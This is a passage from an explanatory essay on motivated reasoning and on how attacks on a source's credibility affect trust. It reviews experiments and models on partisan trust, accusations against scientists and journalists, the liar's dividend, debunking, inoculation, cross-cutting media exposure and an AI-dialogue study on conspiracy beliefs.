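This works whatever she thinks about crime, because her guess already reflects her opinion. Subjects who preferred the Republican Party guessed 56 on average, and those who preferred the Democratic Party guessed 50. The two groups therefore received messages about different numbers, and neither should have learned anything about the source. The design also allows for people who underreact to all evidence or stick to their first opinions, since neither habit would make them trust "greater" more than "less".

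A wish could do that. In Thaler's model, a motivated subject behaves as if she had received a second signal about the source:

log-odds of True News = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *φ* × *d*.

Here *d* is how much she would prefer the message to be true, and *φ* is how strongly her wishes affect her judgment. If *φ* is zero, she follows Bayes' rule.

### What the subjects did

Thaler recruited Americans through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk in June 2018. He excluded people who failed simple checks or rated the two parties equally. Of the 897 who remained, 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. The participants judged messages on nine political topics: crime under Obama, social mobility, racial discrimination in hiring, girls' and boys' maths grades, refugees and crime, scientists' views on climate change, gun laws, journalists' party affiliations, and which party's supporters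 did better in the study itself.

On average, subjects put the chance that a message came from True News 9.1 percentage points higher when it favoured their own party's view than when it favoured the other's. The standard error was 0.6 points, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, subjects trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more and unwelcome ones about 5 points less. The gap grew with partisanship, from an estimated 4 points for someone almost indifferent between the parties to 14 for someone who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. Age, sex, income, education and religion made little difference to the gap.

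This bias is small. If someone says 54.5% when they should have said 50%, they have treated a welcome message as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. That is as weak as the laboratory's "safe" report was for a listener whose trust in it was only 0.2.

The subjects also rated Fake News 6 points more likely to be truthful than True News on the political topics, but not on the neutral ones. If someone's guess was too high, True News would say the answer was lower and Fake News would say it was higher. If they had guessed too high partly because they wanted the answer to be high, the same wish would make the false message more attractive.

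Half the subjects could then revise their guesses. They followed the message more often when it favoured their party, whereas an unbiased group would have been as likely to move towards their party's view as away from it. They also followed the message more often when it moved them away from the average guess than towards it, so messages with no information increased polarization. These differences disappeared among subjects who gave the same rating of the source. Thaler concludes that people moved towards their party's view because they trusted welcome messages more. The evidence is suggestive, but subjects gave the rating and the new guess on the same screen and may have tried to make them consistent.

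Thaler repeated the experiment in July 2019 with 982 partisans and found the effect again, but its size depended on the question. The gap in trust was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. The gap was no longer statistically significant on questions about crime under Obama, maths grades or journalists' politics.

The design relies on subjects giving their true medians. If they privately thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their stated guess, unbiased reasoning would produce the same nine-point gap. Thaler acknowledges that this kind of misreporting could explain his results. A subject might guess hastily, think again on the next screen, and come closer to her party's view. He found that subjects spent about 15 seconds on the screen whether the message was welcome or unwelcome, so they weren't lingering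 over good news. But equal times don't rule out second thoughts that occur with both kinds of message. (If thinking longer reliably brings people closer to their party, that may itself be motivated reasoning.)

Some subjects might have wanted to give answers that favoured their party, even if they lost points by it. Thaler replies that such people would have expressed their loyalty in the first guess and had no reason to change it. This partly answers the objection, but a strong supporter might have favoured their party a second time. Subjects weren't maximising their points, since they averaged about 66 per rating and could have guaranteed themselves 75 by answering "5 in 10" every time.

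### How a wish affects the chance that a report is fake

The host's listener may have no feelings about the laboratory, but she wants the host to be right about the water. That is hard to believe if she also thinks the laboratory contradicting him is honest. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) sets out a formal approach to how wanting to believe one thing can distort other beliefs. For example, wanting to think well of a politician can distort what a person believes about the newspapers that report on him.

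Denter (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, applies a similar idea to voters. In his model, climate change is either mild or severe, and each voter receives a report about which it is. Some reports are fake, meaning they are unrelated to the truth. An unbiased voter judges her report using the actual share of fakes. A motivated voter chooses to believe whatever share, from 0 to 1, makes her feel best about the future.

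Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that climate change is severe. One report in five is fake, and fake reports are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Genuine reports are right 80% of the time. A report then has a 74% chance of being alarming if climate change is severe and a 26% chance if it is mild, so an alarming report should raise her estimate to 55%. If she is motivated, she instead decides that the alarming report is certainly fake and stays at 30%, but she treats a reassuring report as certainly genuine.

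| Credence that climate change is severe | Before the report | After an alarming report | After a reassuring report | Average of the two, weighted by how likely each report is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased voter | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Motivated voter | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The last column shows what a wish adds to the unbiased account. The unbiased voter may end up more worried or less, but on average she expects no change. The motivated voter could predict before reading anything that she will probably end up less worried, which breaks the same averaging rule that ruled out the psychoanalyst's diagnosis. She distrusts a report because it is unpleasant, whereas an unbiased person distrusts it because it seems improbable. Two voters can therefore start with the same credence, read the same reports and still come to disagree when one of them dreads the answer and the other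 doesn't.

These errors can change an election. Suppose acting needlessly would be as bad as failing to act when climate change is severe. A voter then supports strong measures only if she puts the probability that it is severe above 0.50. The alarming report would persuade the unbiased voter but not the motivated one. In Denter's model, both politicians propose the weaker policy because it wins, even though they know that climate change is severe.

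If severe climate change would do enough harm, this is the only possible outcome. Denter also considers milder threats, in a version where voters misjudge how informative a report is instead of whether it is fake. Politicians still propose the weaker policy if voters don't trust the government to act, but a better outcome is also possible. A voter who is sure that the government will adopt expensive measures may prefer to think they are needed, so she believes an alarming report. If voters trust the government to choose the right policy, politicians can win by proposing it. Denter's data show that, across 19 countries, governments that people trust more tend to do better on climate policy. This could have many other causes, and the data don't test how voters treat unwelcome reports.

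Contaminated water is bad news, so a wish for comfort can't explain why the host's listener believes him either. Thaler's results suggest that the listener may instead want to be loyal to the host, or to have been right about the water company all along. He found that people favoured beliefs that supported their political identity, even when those beliefs were gloomy. Republicans, for example, trusted messages that violent crime had risen.

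### How much earlier beliefs explain

Thaler's experiment is good evidence that wishes can affect trust, but it doesn't show that they cause most of the distrust people feel towards unwelcome sources. He removed everything an unbiased person could react to, but in ordinary life those things are still there and can have large effects. Prior belief alone put the two neighbours 25 points apart when they judged an unknown laboratory, compared with the 9 points Thaler attributes to motive. People also have different experiences of institutions. Someone who once worked for a laboratory that hid bad results has more reason than her neighbour to distrust laboratories.

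Thaler lists three earlier experiments with informative messages in which people responded more strongly to good news than to bad, and five that found no clear evidence of this. He thinks the usual designs hide the effect because people underreact to evidence of every kind. He may be right, but if the effect disappears whenever people have real evidence to think about, it may also matter less outside the laboratory.

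*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs Bayes' rule would have required. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer. This counts against some theorists' expectation that clever people will be more biased because they are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. Less analytic people could still be biased by their wishes.

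The strongest reply to the argument that earlier beliefs explain trust is that those beliefs may have come from earlier wishes. A woman who distrusts the laboratory because she already thinks the water is bad may be reasoning correctly from a belief she adopted for poor reasons. The subjects' greater trust in Fake News fits this suggestion. Thaler also found that the gap between a subject's trust in pro-Republican and pro-Democratic messages explained 13% of the variation in how partisan their initial guesses were. Age, sex, race, education, income, religion and how their state had voted together explained 7%. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and the direction of cause is uncertain.

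To tell the two explanations apart, we need data on which their predictions differ. An unbiased person's trust shouldn't respond to a message whose likelihood ratio is 1, and her beliefs shouldn't shift in a direction she could have predicted. In Thaler's data, the trust ratings test the first prediction and the revised guesses test the second. Both tests depend on the accuracy of the stated medians.

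A more direct method would change what people want without changing their information. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only experiments of this kind can succeed, and that researchers had yet to carry one out cleanly. In the town, an experimenter could choose half the residents at random and promise them $50 if the water turned out to be clean. The two halves would have the same beliefs on average before reading the laboratory's report, so if the half promised money then trusted the laboratory more, the promise would be the cause. Party loyalty is harder to change on its own, because reminding someone that she is a Republican may strengthen her wish to agree with Republicans but may also bring to mind facts and arguments she has heard from them.

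### An excuse for people who already want one

Denter's motivated voter can decide that a report is fake without giving a reason. Real people seem to be more constrained. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can find justifications that look reasonable. Thaler thinks that real information limits how far people can distort their beliefs, and that very precise evidence would bring motivated people's beliefs closer together.

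Denter allows for such limits by adding a penalty for distortion. If the penalty is the same however much a voter distorts, she accepts weak bad news, which hardly worries her, and dismisses strong bad news. If the penalty rises steeply with the distortion, she plays down moderately bad news most and accepts overwhelming evidence almost at face value. In both versions, voters judge their reports fairly when the penalty is large enough.

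A speaker who attacks a source can make it easier to dismiss. Suppose severe climate change would harm the voter in the table by 2 units whatever the government did, and by another 1 if it did nothing, which is what she expects. Lowering her credence from 0.55 to 0.30 would then spare her about 0.75 units of worry. If thinking up a reason to dismiss the alarming report takes 1 unit of effort and discomfort, she will accept the report. If a politician has already told her that climate scientists invent results to get grants, and repeating this takes only 0.5 units, she will dismiss the report. He has saved her the trouble of finding an excuse, without changing what she wants or showing her that the charge is true.

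Thaler's effect is small, which suggests why a listener might need this help. A push of 1.2 to 1 against the laboratory would lower her trust in it only from 0.90 to 0.88. She would need the 36-to-1 evidence worked out earlier to reach 0.20 by fair reasoning. If the same small push recurred with every report, it could get her there after about 20 reports, but Thaler didn't test this, because his subjects knew that the computer chose a new source for every question. The host's charge lets her make the whole change at once and feel that she has a reason.

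Speakers can also learn what an audience wants to hear. Hörner and Onuchic mention a later experiment by Thaler in which people with an incentive to seem truthful tailored false reports to their readers' political wishes. A host who notices which of his accusations bring the most approving calls could find the right excuse by trial and error, without planning to deceive anyone.

Wanting an accusation to be true doesn't make it false. A resident who has hated the water company for years may be delighted by a bank record showing that it bribed the laboratory, but her delight doesn't make the record weaker evidence. To check whether her wish is affecting her judgment, she can imagine a similar accusation against someone she likes. If a caller claimed, with no evidence, that a bottled-water firm was paying the host to frighten people, she would probably ask for proof, so she should ask the host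 for proof too.

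## Experiments that attack a source and measure the effect

Researchers can test an attack on a source by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who didn't see it. An attack can have four effects, which reports of such experiments often fail to distinguish. After the host's accusation, residents might trust the laboratory less, trust laboratories in general less, become more certain that the water is bad, or learn less from the laboratory's later reports. One effect can occur without the others. A resident might decide that this laboratory is dishonest but still trust other laboratories, or believe the accusation but keep her opinion of the water because it is based on what her doctor told her.

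### Attacks on scientists

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students twelve scientific claims, each credited to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so few students were likely to have a firm opinion already. A sentence of criticism followed six of the claims, and the other six appeared alone. The students rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 American states.

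In one example, a Dr. Martinez claims that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The table describes the six criticisms of him and gives, for each type of criticism, the average shift against a claim across all twelve topics.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Investigators found that he fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
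| Investigators found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Many researchers in his field feel that he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Mentioning the consulting fee or the earlier fraud did about as much damage as mentioning the missing control group, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than a purely personal attack. The remarks about his degree and sloppiness had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues note that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine, and suggest that this tactic may be part of the sites' success.

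The four stronger criticisms did not differ significantly from one another, but they may not be equally powerful. The earlier fraud had the largest effect in both experiments. Participants also had little besides Dr. Martinez's word to support the foot-powder claim, so any serious doubt about him could have removed nearly all its support. Barnes and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why alleging fraud in the study itself did no more damage than pointing out a flaw in it. The criticisms might differ more if they concerned a drug supported by ten independent trials.

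A criticism that only undercuts a claim should return people to the opinion they held before they heard the claim. Some participants may have gone further. One claim had an average rating of 3.03 when presented without criticism, and a shift of 0.79 would take it to 3.82, on the "oppose" side of the scale's midpoint. Opposing the claim would be a mistake if people had started out neutral. But they may have been sceptical of such unfamiliar claims from the start, and Barnes and colleagues had no group that rated a claim without a scientist behind it.

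Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on a scientist's ability are weaker than attacks on his honesty. The wording of the charges could also explain the difference. Investigators from the National Science Foundation's ethics committee had established the fraud, while unnamed colleagues only felt that the scientist was sloppy, so participants had better grounds for accepting the charge of fraud. An official finding that Dr. Martinez had mixed up his samples might have done just as much damage.

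The questionnaire also presented every criticism as plain information, with no rival who stood to gain from it. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a criticism they have little reason to doubt, whereas the host's listener must first decide whether to believe him. In a later post on a London School of Economics blog, Barnes and his co-authors called for more studies, preferably with different materials and methods.

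People don't always treat a financial interest as a reason for distrust. *Rational vigilance of motivated communication* (2025) describes two experiments in which 626 and 555 participants in the United States judged advice about money, property and medicine. Participants discounted advice when a selfish adviser would gain by manipulating them, but less so when the adviser seemed benevolent. When adviser and participant would share the gains, the incentive increased trust. These judgments closely matched a rational model. On this evidence, people can distinguish a fee that rewards a laboratory for accurate results from one that rewards it for convenient results, if someone tells them which it is.

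### Attacks on journalists

Van Erkel and Soontjens (2022), in *Attacking the Gatekeepers*, showed people in Belgium tweets in which political parties accused the public broadcaster of either bias or inaccuracy. Accusing the broadcaster of bias made people think it more biased, but did not make them think the traditional media as a whole more biased or reduce their trust in those media. Accusing it of inaccuracy had no detectable effect on what people thought of the media.

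*Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,330 people that tested the stronger charge of spreading disinformation. The accusation lowered people's trust in the accused outlet and made its report seem less accurate. Only people with strongly populist attitudes also lost trust in the media in general. The accusing politician lost little trust, and using the phrase "fake news" did not make the accusation more effective.

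Disinformation implies an intention to deceive, whereas a factual error can be an honest mistake. Together with the results for scientists, this suggests that people react more strongly to doubts about a source's honesty than to doubts about its competence, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. A direct test would have the same politician call the same error a lie to some people and a blunder to others. If people do react more strongly to doubts about honesty, the host's accusation of corruption would hurt the laboratory's credibility more than an accusation of carelessness.

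An attack on one outlet may be less likely to spread distrust to the rest than criticism of the media in general. Van Erkel and Soontjens describe a 2019 American experiment by Van Duyn and Collier, in which reading what politicians and other elites say about fake news reduced trust in the media generally. Such talk can refer to the media as a whole, while the Belgian tweets singled out one broadcaster. Belgians also trust their media more than people in many other countries do, which could explain the different results instead.

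In an experiment that Smith published in 2010, Americans read a newspaper article along with a statement by Barack Obama or John McCain that the *Los Angeles Times* was biased. The statement made readers see the paper as more biased, whatever the article contained, but only if they already leaned towards the politician who made it.

Daniel Tamul and colleagues showed people tweets in which Donald Trump accused journalists of "fake news". Their first study found no direct effect. In their second study, people who read more of these tweets found a news story about victims of Hurricane Maria more credible. PsyPost's headline, *New study suggests Donald Trump's fake news attacks are backfiring* (2020), attributes this to the attacks, but the article also quotes Tamul's warning that people who read more tweets may simply be more engaged in politics. If so, that engagement could explain why they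 found the story more credible.

### Calling a true report false

A politician can also respond to a damaging report by calling it fake. When the report is true, the benefit of doing this is called the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party.

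In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a reply from the politician, written by the researchers, that called the story false and misleading. Other participants saw no reply. One version of the reply suggested that it is hard to know what is real any more, and drew on statements such as the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's "You can forge anything these days." Another blamed the politician's opponents.

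Among people who had read about the remark, the first version of the reply raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. Among people who had watched the remark on video, the replies usually did not raise support. The exception was the version blaming opponents, which raised it by 0.14 standard deviations in an experiment held just after the 2022 elections.

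Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, so these gains did not depend entirely on party loyalty. Smith's readers, by contrast, responded only to politicians they already leaned towards.

The replies had a less clear effect on whether participants believed the story. Three experiments found no significant change, but the question was whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which they could have taken to mean the politician's own version. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician had made the remark. Of the participants who saw no reply, 44% agreed, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two kinds of reply. A reply may therefore win support partly by creating doubt about the story, though it might also make the politician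 look willing to fight back.

Trust in the media did not change when the politician called the story false instead of saying nothing. It was already low, since only 23% to 33% of those who saw no reply trusted the media. The researchers had also removed signs of which outlet ran the story, to keep attention on the politician, so the experiments can't show what happens to trust in a named outlet.

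It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from attacking the report. A politician who calls a story false is denying it as well, and some people will believe the denial. The remaining experiment tested this by comparing the claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying a story.

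### When an authority denies a claim

When the laboratory calls the host's claim false, people learn something about the laboratory as well as about the water. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief*, studied this with computer simulations instead of human participants. Their simulated observers watch an authority decide whether to "debunk" a claim, meaning to declare publicly that it is false. They assume that it weighs the choice as follows:

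total utility = *b* × (effect on the claim's side) + *a* × (fit with the truth).

The effect on the claim's side is negative if the authority debunks the claim and zero if it says nothing. The authority's bias, *b*, is positive if it favours that side and negative if it benefits from harming it. The fit with the truth is best when the authority debunks a false claim or leaves a true one alone, and *a* is how much the authority cares about this fit. Observers who see a debunking use Bayes' rule to jointly revise their beliefs about the claim, the authority's bias and its concern for accuracy.

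The two kinds of laboratory from the earlier arithmetic show how disagreement on one question can spread to another. Suppose a resident has a credence of 0.80 that the tap water is contaminated, his neighbour has a credence of 0.20, and both trust the laboratory at 0.50. After a "safe" report, his credence falls to 0.70 and hers to 0.13, which narrows the gap only from 60 points to 57. His trust in the laboratory drops to 0.21, but hers drops only to 0.43. The laboratory then reports that the town's reservoir is safe. Both started with a credence of 0.50 that the reservoir was contaminated, but he ends at 0.45 and she at 0.39, only because they disagreed about the tap water.

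Radkani and colleagues ran 243 simulations, each with two groups. One group thought claims from a certain side were 80% likely to be true, and the other thought they were 20% likely. Both groups started with the same opinion of an authority, which then debunked five of the claims. The groups came to agree in a minority of simulations. Most often they stayed divided about the claims, and in some of these simulations they also became divided about the authority's honesty.

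Debunking worked best when people were unsure about the topic and thought the authority cared about accuracy. It also helped if they thought the authority was impartial or favoured the side it was debunking. Radkani and colleagues give the example of Arizona's Republican governor, who rejected claims of voter fraud after the 2020 election. But people had to be fairly sure the authority was on their side. If they weren't, those who believed the claims soon concluded that it was biased against them.

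When the authority moved on to a related topic on which the groups agreed, its debunking usually made their beliefs diverge. The median gap was about 8 percentage points, and the largest was about 30. The gap was largest when the groups had very different opinions of the authority after the first topic. In some simulations, though, the authority regained some of the trust it had lost.

These results don't show how often debunking fails in real life, because the share of failures depends on which starting beliefs the researchers chose to simulate. The simulations also have no rival speaker, but their results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which the host gains by making his listeners doubt the laboratory before it reports.

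### Warnings meant to protect people

Researchers who want to protect people from misinformation use a similar technique, called inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. They warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened version of the misleading argument with a rebuttal. The host did much the same when he falsely warned his listeners about the laboratory and explained why official tests would supposedly miss the problem.

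In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues published an experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. This gain disappeared if people also saw a website claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed a petition rejecting this. Warning people beforehand that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain. Adding details about the petition to the warning, such as its fake signatures and how few signers had any background in climate science, preserved about two-thirds.

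The short warning attacks a source without giving people anything to check. The longer one gives facts they could look up. It worked better, though it also contained more arguments of every kind. This is encouraging for honest speakers, who can usually supply such details. But a dishonest speaker can invent them, and an audience that never checks won't notice.

A warning that protects people from false claims is less useful if it also makes them stop believing true ones. Suppose someone believes 70 of 100 true headlines and 40 of 100 false ones. If a warning improves her judgment, she might still believe 70 of the true headlines but only 20 of the false ones. If it only makes her more suspicious, she might also believe 20 of the false headlines, but just 48 of the true ones. An experiment that tested only false headlines would find the warning equally effective in both cases.

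Researchers disagree about whether online inoculation games help players recognise misinformation or only make them more suspicious. In games such as *Bad News*, players pose as producers of misinformation to learn their tricks. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that the games made players more inclined to call any headline false, without helping them tell true from false. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*, pooled a larger set of inoculation experiments and reached the opposite conclusion. The results may differ partly because the two analyses included different interventions and headlines. An average across inoculation experiments can also hide cases in which a particular warning only makes people suspicious.

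Warnings can also shift trust from one kind of source to another. *How news coverage of misinformation shapes perceptions and trust* (Thorson, 2024) reports two experiments in which news stories about misinformation lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print news. Thorson's explanation is that the stories made people value traditional journalistic standards more. These were ordinary news stories, not inoculation messages, but the results show that alarm about false information need not lower trust in every source. Whether this shift improves people's judgment depends on how reliable their print news is.

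### Learning from the next report

None of the experiments described here isolated how much less people learn from a source's later reports after an attack, which is the effect that matters most to an audience's ability to learn. Tamul and colleagues came close by having participants judge a news story after reading Trump's tweets, but rating a story as credible is different from changing one's mind because of it. Thaler's experiment couldn't show the effect either, because it used a new source for every question.

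An experimenter could measure how much learning the attack prevents in the town by dividing residents at random into four groups. Two would hear the host's charge and two would not, and one group of each pair would then read the laboratory's report. With the earlier figures, the report lowers belief in contamination by 37 points among people who still trust the laboratory at 0.9, but by only 4 points among those whose trust has fallen to 0.2. The difference of 33 points is the learning that the attack prevented. The experimenter needs the groups that don't read the report because the charge by itself might change people's opinion of the water.

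Some residents should also receive a report from the laboratory that the water is contaminated, to test whether the accusation makes people discount only its "safe" results or everything it publishes.

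## What contrary evidence can still do after a source has been discredited

People can still learn from a source they distrust. In the earlier calculation, a listener who gave the laboratory only a one-in-five chance of being honest still learned a little from its "safe" report. Real audiences may learn more than that, or they may soon lose what they learn.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

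In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival, CNN. Most already had a low opinion of CNN, and they had heard Donald Trump attack its credibility for years. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla said earlier research had suggested that such an audience might resist CNN completely.

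Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and almost no CNN, and invited them by letter to take paid surveys. The 763 participants had an average age of 54 and reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, 92% called themselves Republicans. Broockman and Kalla offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN on weekday evenings from 31 August to 25 September. To be paid, these viewers had to pass quizzes on the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. They watched 5.8 hours a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). That comes to about 23 hours and $350 per person.

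Broockman and Kalla surveyed all the participants again three days after the payments stopped. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, the paid viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also felt slightly less warmly towards Trump. Their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted.

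The paid viewers became 0.20 standard deviations more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. They learned from CNN even though their opinion of it did not improve.

This may have been possible because much of what CNN reported was new to the viewers. During those weeks CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect people from Covid, and Fox devoted 2,086. In Nguyen's terms, the viewers were partly in a bubble. Someone who has never heard that infection rates are higher in her country than elsewhere has no answer ready when a rival channel reports it. The radio host's listener is harder to reach because he has already given her an answer.

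The experiment doesn't show that Trump's attacks on CNN had no effect. Nearly all the participants had presumably heard the attacks, so they couldn't be compared with people who hadn't, and they might have learned much more from a channel that no one had attacked. They had also agreed to watch CNN for money, and the quizzes gave them a reason to pay attention that most viewers don't have.

By late November, about two months later, most of them had gone back to Fox and, Lempinen reports, to their former opinions. Kalla was more cautious in the Yale magazine, which describes the later data as inconclusive but says many of the effects seemed to have disappeared. He and Broockman think a favourite channel keeps reinforcing its viewers' beliefs, so the effects of a month of other news don't last long once they return to it. They published the results in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes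 Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

### Whether corrections backfire

A more pessimistic prediction, known as the backfire effect, was that CNN's reports would make the viewers *more* confident in what they already believed. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the best-known case of this effect in 2010. They gave students a news article in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction were more likely to believe the weapons had existed than conservatives who read only the article.

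Later experiments did not support the conclusion many people drew from this, that facts generally strengthen the false beliefs they contradict. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and reported in 2019 that none had backfired. In 2022 Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that the false claims whose corrections seemed to backfire tended to be ones that people rated inconsistently when asked twice, so some apparent backfires may have been measurement error.

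Nyhan and Reifler also ran an experiment with Wood and Porter on Trump's claims in the 2016 campaign. His supporters believed a claim less after reading a correction, but they thought no worse of him. People can evidently accept a fact without changing sides, as the Fox viewers did when they learned from CNN.

A denial can still strengthen a belief if the audience has learned to treat denials as a sign of guilt. Most experiments on corrections didn't first teach participants to do this, so they can't rule out a backfire among listeners whom a speaker has taught to distrust denials. But the risk of making matters worse appears small based on these experiments, so anyone with a true correction should usually publish it.

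### Reports that the attack doesn't cover

The host accused the laboratory, the newspaper and the doctors, but not the university two counties away. If the listener still trusts the university's chemists, a "safe" report from them should change her belief as much as the laboratory's would have before the broadcast. The host can accuse the university afterwards, but he would then have to claim that yet another institution was bribed. This gives speakers another reason to attack "the experts" as a class, since that leaves fewer people outside the accusation.

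Contrary evidence can also come from a member of the group the audience trusts. In a 2021 study by Sophia Pink and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican politicians endorse the Covid vaccine became more willing to be vaccinated than those who saw Democrats endorse it. A regular caller to the host's programme who had her own tap tested might persuade listeners more than another statement from the laboratory would. She risks being expelled from the group, though, as Edgar Welch was when users of the Pizzagate forum decided he was an actor.

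Testimony against interest works even when the audience doesn't trust the witness. Suppose a bottled-water company, which would profit from fear of tap water, tests the tap water and calls it safe. The listener thinks there is only a 0.2 probability that the company is honest, and that a dishonest company would always say "contaminated". When the company says "safe", she can therefore infer that it is honest and give the report its full strength of 9 to 1. Her credence that the water is contaminated falls from 0.70 to 0.21.

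Adam Berinsky found something similar in experiments on the rumour that Barack Obama's health-care law would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. A denial from a Republican politician was especially effective, including among people who weren't Republicans. The politician had nothing to gain by defending Obama's law. He was also from Republican readers' own party, so it is hard to tell which of these facts explains the denial's effect on them.

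Some evidence requires very little trust in anyone. The listener could test her own tap water for lead with a kit, and she would have to trust only her own eyes and the kit's maker, whom the host hasn't accused. But a lead test doesn't detect solvents or bacteria, and because the charge of "contamination" is vague, the host can move on to something the kit can't detect.

### Attaching a rebuttal to the original message

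Even a convincing rebuttal does little if people have forgotten it by the time they next hear the claim. The host is on air every day, while the laboratory may get one article in the newspaper. In *Poison Parasite Counter*, Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues tested a way to help people remember a rebuttal from the side with fewer chances to speak. The "poison" is a strong counter-message, preferably one that shows the rival to be dishonest. The "parasite" is a close copy of the rival's advertisement, with the counter-message written over it. Seeing the real advertisement later should remind people of the rebuttal, because people remember something more easily when they encounter things that were present when they learned it.

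In one test, Americans saw advertisements for five invented candidates. After the advertisement for one of them, Walter McKinley, some participants saw a copy of it with criticisms laid over the top, while others saw the same criticisms in a different design. The two replies worked equally well when the researchers asked for opinions straight away, so the copy wasn't simply a better advertisement. But when the researchers waited until participants had read other material and seen McKinley's advertisement again, those who had seen the copy were 0.63 standard deviations less likely to say they would vote for him than those who had seen the other design.

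In a longer test lasting just over two weeks, participants saw McKinley's advertisement nine times but saw a reply, either the ordinary one or the copy, only once, on the third day. By the sixth day, the ordinary reply no longer had a detectable effect. On the sixteenth day, people who had seen the copy were still 0.74 standard deviations less willing to vote for him than people who had seen the ordinary reply. Of the 557 participants who started, 330 completed all five surveys.

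Reproducing a rival's advertisement alongside criticisms of it also worked against a real politician. Before the 2018 Democratic primary for governor of Michigan, 299 people from other states decided which of two candidates should receive a ten-cent donation from the researchers. Of those who saw Gretchen Whitmer's advertisement with no reply, 90% chose her. The share was 75% after a real advertisement by her opponent, Shri Thanedar, and 61% or 57% after versions that reproduced her advertisement alongside his criticisms. The difference between those versions and Thanedar's real advertisement was statistically significant only at the 10% level, so it is weaker evidence than the difference between those versions and no reply.

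Cialdini and colleagues present the technique as a defence against deceptive advertisers with large budgets. But the technique is also a way to discredit a source, and the criticism doesn't have to be true. The host could show his followers a copy of the laboratory's report, with its logo and layout, stamped "paid for by the water company". Each genuine report would then remind them of the charge. The experiments measured opinions of a candidate or company, not whether people had become better at telling true claims from false ones. Few participants can have had any loyalty to Walter McKinley, so it is uncertain how well the technique would work on a host's regular audience.

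### Arguing with an AI about a conspiracy theory

Conspiracy believers are a harder test, because distrust of official sources is usually part of the theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. An AI model restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating of 50 or above then discussed the theory with an AI that tried to change their minds, and rated their confidence again.

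Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the standard version of the conversation. To find out why, Costello and colleagues changed one feature at a time for other participants, 1,290 people in all. The table shows the average fall for some versions.

| What the researchers changed | Fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
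| They told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| They presented the exchange to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
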